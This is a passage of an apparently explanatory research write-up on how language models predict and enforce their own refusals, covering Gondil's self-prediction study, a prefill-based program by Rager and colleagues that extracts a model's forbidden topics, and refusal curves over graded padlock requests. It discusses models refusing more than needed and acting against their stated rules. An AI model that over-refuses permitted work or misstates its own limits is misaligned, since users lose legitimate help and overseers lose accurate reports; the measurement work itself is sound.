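The overall figures are less impressive than they look, because the models' responses to most requests were easy to predict. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests at level 3 and 57% of the likely harmful ones at level 4. If they also answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, someone who knew only the levels could predict refusal only for levels 4 and 5 and be right about 93% of the time overall. A model could match that by recognising how harmful a request looks, with no special insight into itself.

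Comparing a model's predictions with another model's would help to settle this, but Gondil's study doesn't do so. *Looking Inward* (2024) makes this comparison for a different behaviour, whether hints or follow-up questions influence a model's answers. After training, a Llama model predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5% accuracy. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a model's predictions draw on knowledge of its own behaviour or of how such models generally behave.

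To separate a model's ability to distinguish the two outcomes from a general bias towards predicting refusal, Gondil used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. If a model predicts 98% of its refusals and wrongly predicts refusal for 10% of the requests it answers, d′ is 2.05 + 1.28, or about 3.3. Llama scored 3.29, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, even though it was the least accurate of the four models. It could distinguish requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal far too often, including about 31% of the time for requests it consistently answered.

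Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but then helped in 60 cases, and made the opposite error in only 3. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, at 45 and 55. Sonnet 4's imbalance could come from weak enforcement, where the model doesn't fully apply the rule it gives, or equally from a wrong estimate of where its limits lie.

The definition of refusal also changes the results. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request and help with another. Llama's accuracy hardly changed. A model that predicts a refusal and then gives a partial answer may be right or wrong, depending on which part the observer considers important.

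### Mapping forbidden topics from answers

Instead of asking a model about one request at a time, researchers can try to recover a complete list of the topics it refuses. Rager and colleagues built a program that does this in repeated cycles:

1. Ask the model about a sensitive topic and supply the first words of its answer, so that it continues with a list of forbidden topics.
2. Remove duplicates from the list.
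3. Have the model write six requests about each new topic, and then respond to them. If it refuses at least half the time, record the topic as forbidden.
4. Choose one of the recorded topics at random and start again from there.

The third step matters because a model may list topics that it is willing to discuss. Realistic requests also worked better than a standard question, such as asking what the model thinks of a topic. The standard question detected refusals about fraud, for example, but missed refusals that depended on the kind of request, such as a request for the model's personal preferences.

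Rager and colleagues checked their method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. The method found 31 of them according to the paper's abstract, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the 83% given in the text. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts.

Both methods found every trained topic in the harm-related categories, such as privacy, misinformation and malicious uses. Most of the topics they missed involved treating the model as a person, for instance by sharing a dream with it. These results measure how many trained topics the methods found, but not how many of the other topics they reported were mistakes or refusals that the developers never intended.

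Asking directly was much less successful with a 70B DeepSeek R1 model. Direct questions did not reveal the politically sensitive topics that the program found, which match known Chinese censorship. A model's account of its own rules can therefore be almost complete in one case and omit the most important part in another. For most commercial models, outsiders can't check how complete the account is because the training data is secret.

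### What a series of borderline requests adds

A single hesitant answer doesn't show where a model's limit lies or how firmly the model keeps to it. A series of requests can show both. Suppose an experimenter writes requests about opening padlocks and orders them by how suspicious they are, from a lost key to an obvious burglary. If x is a request's place in this order, a common way to describe the results is

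P(refuse | x) = σ(k(x − x₀))

Here x₀ is the point at which the model refuses half the time, and k is how quickly refusals increase around it. The model refuses a request half a step beyond x₀ 88% of the time when k = 4, but only 56% of the time when k = 0.5. The same hesitant answer could come from a model with a sharp limit, if the request fell exactly on it, or from a model with a vague limit that extends over many requests.

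Estimating such a curve takes many answers. If a model refuses half the time, the refusal rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points in a sample of ten, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100. The method for mapping topics uses only six requests per topic, so a topic the model refuses 40% of the time would have a 46% chance of being recorded as forbidden, if the outcomes are independent. The map also doesn't distinguish topics the model refuses half the time from those it always refuses.

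Small samples can make limits look sharper than they are. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. But with one answer to each of three wordings, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Nearly every request would have fallen outside that range even if the model had been choosing at random. Collecting several answers to each wording would fix this and show whether the variation came from the wording or from chance.

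The experimenter can use the same requests to plot a second curve, showing how often the model calls the act wrong when asked separately. If the model starts to call requests wrong at step 4 but doesn't usually refuse until step 7, its actions conflict with its judgment on the requests in between. A sharp rise in refusals at step 7 would suggest a firm rule that is narrower than the model's moral judgment, while a gradual rise from step 4 onwards would better fit a weakly enforced rule. The institute's experiment on Mythos 5 had a similar design, but it varied the number of clarifications instead of the level of suspicion. The model's stated judgment changed after about four clarifications, but its behaviour had still not changed after sixteen, so the experiment did not show the gradual rise in restraint expected from a weakly enforced rule.
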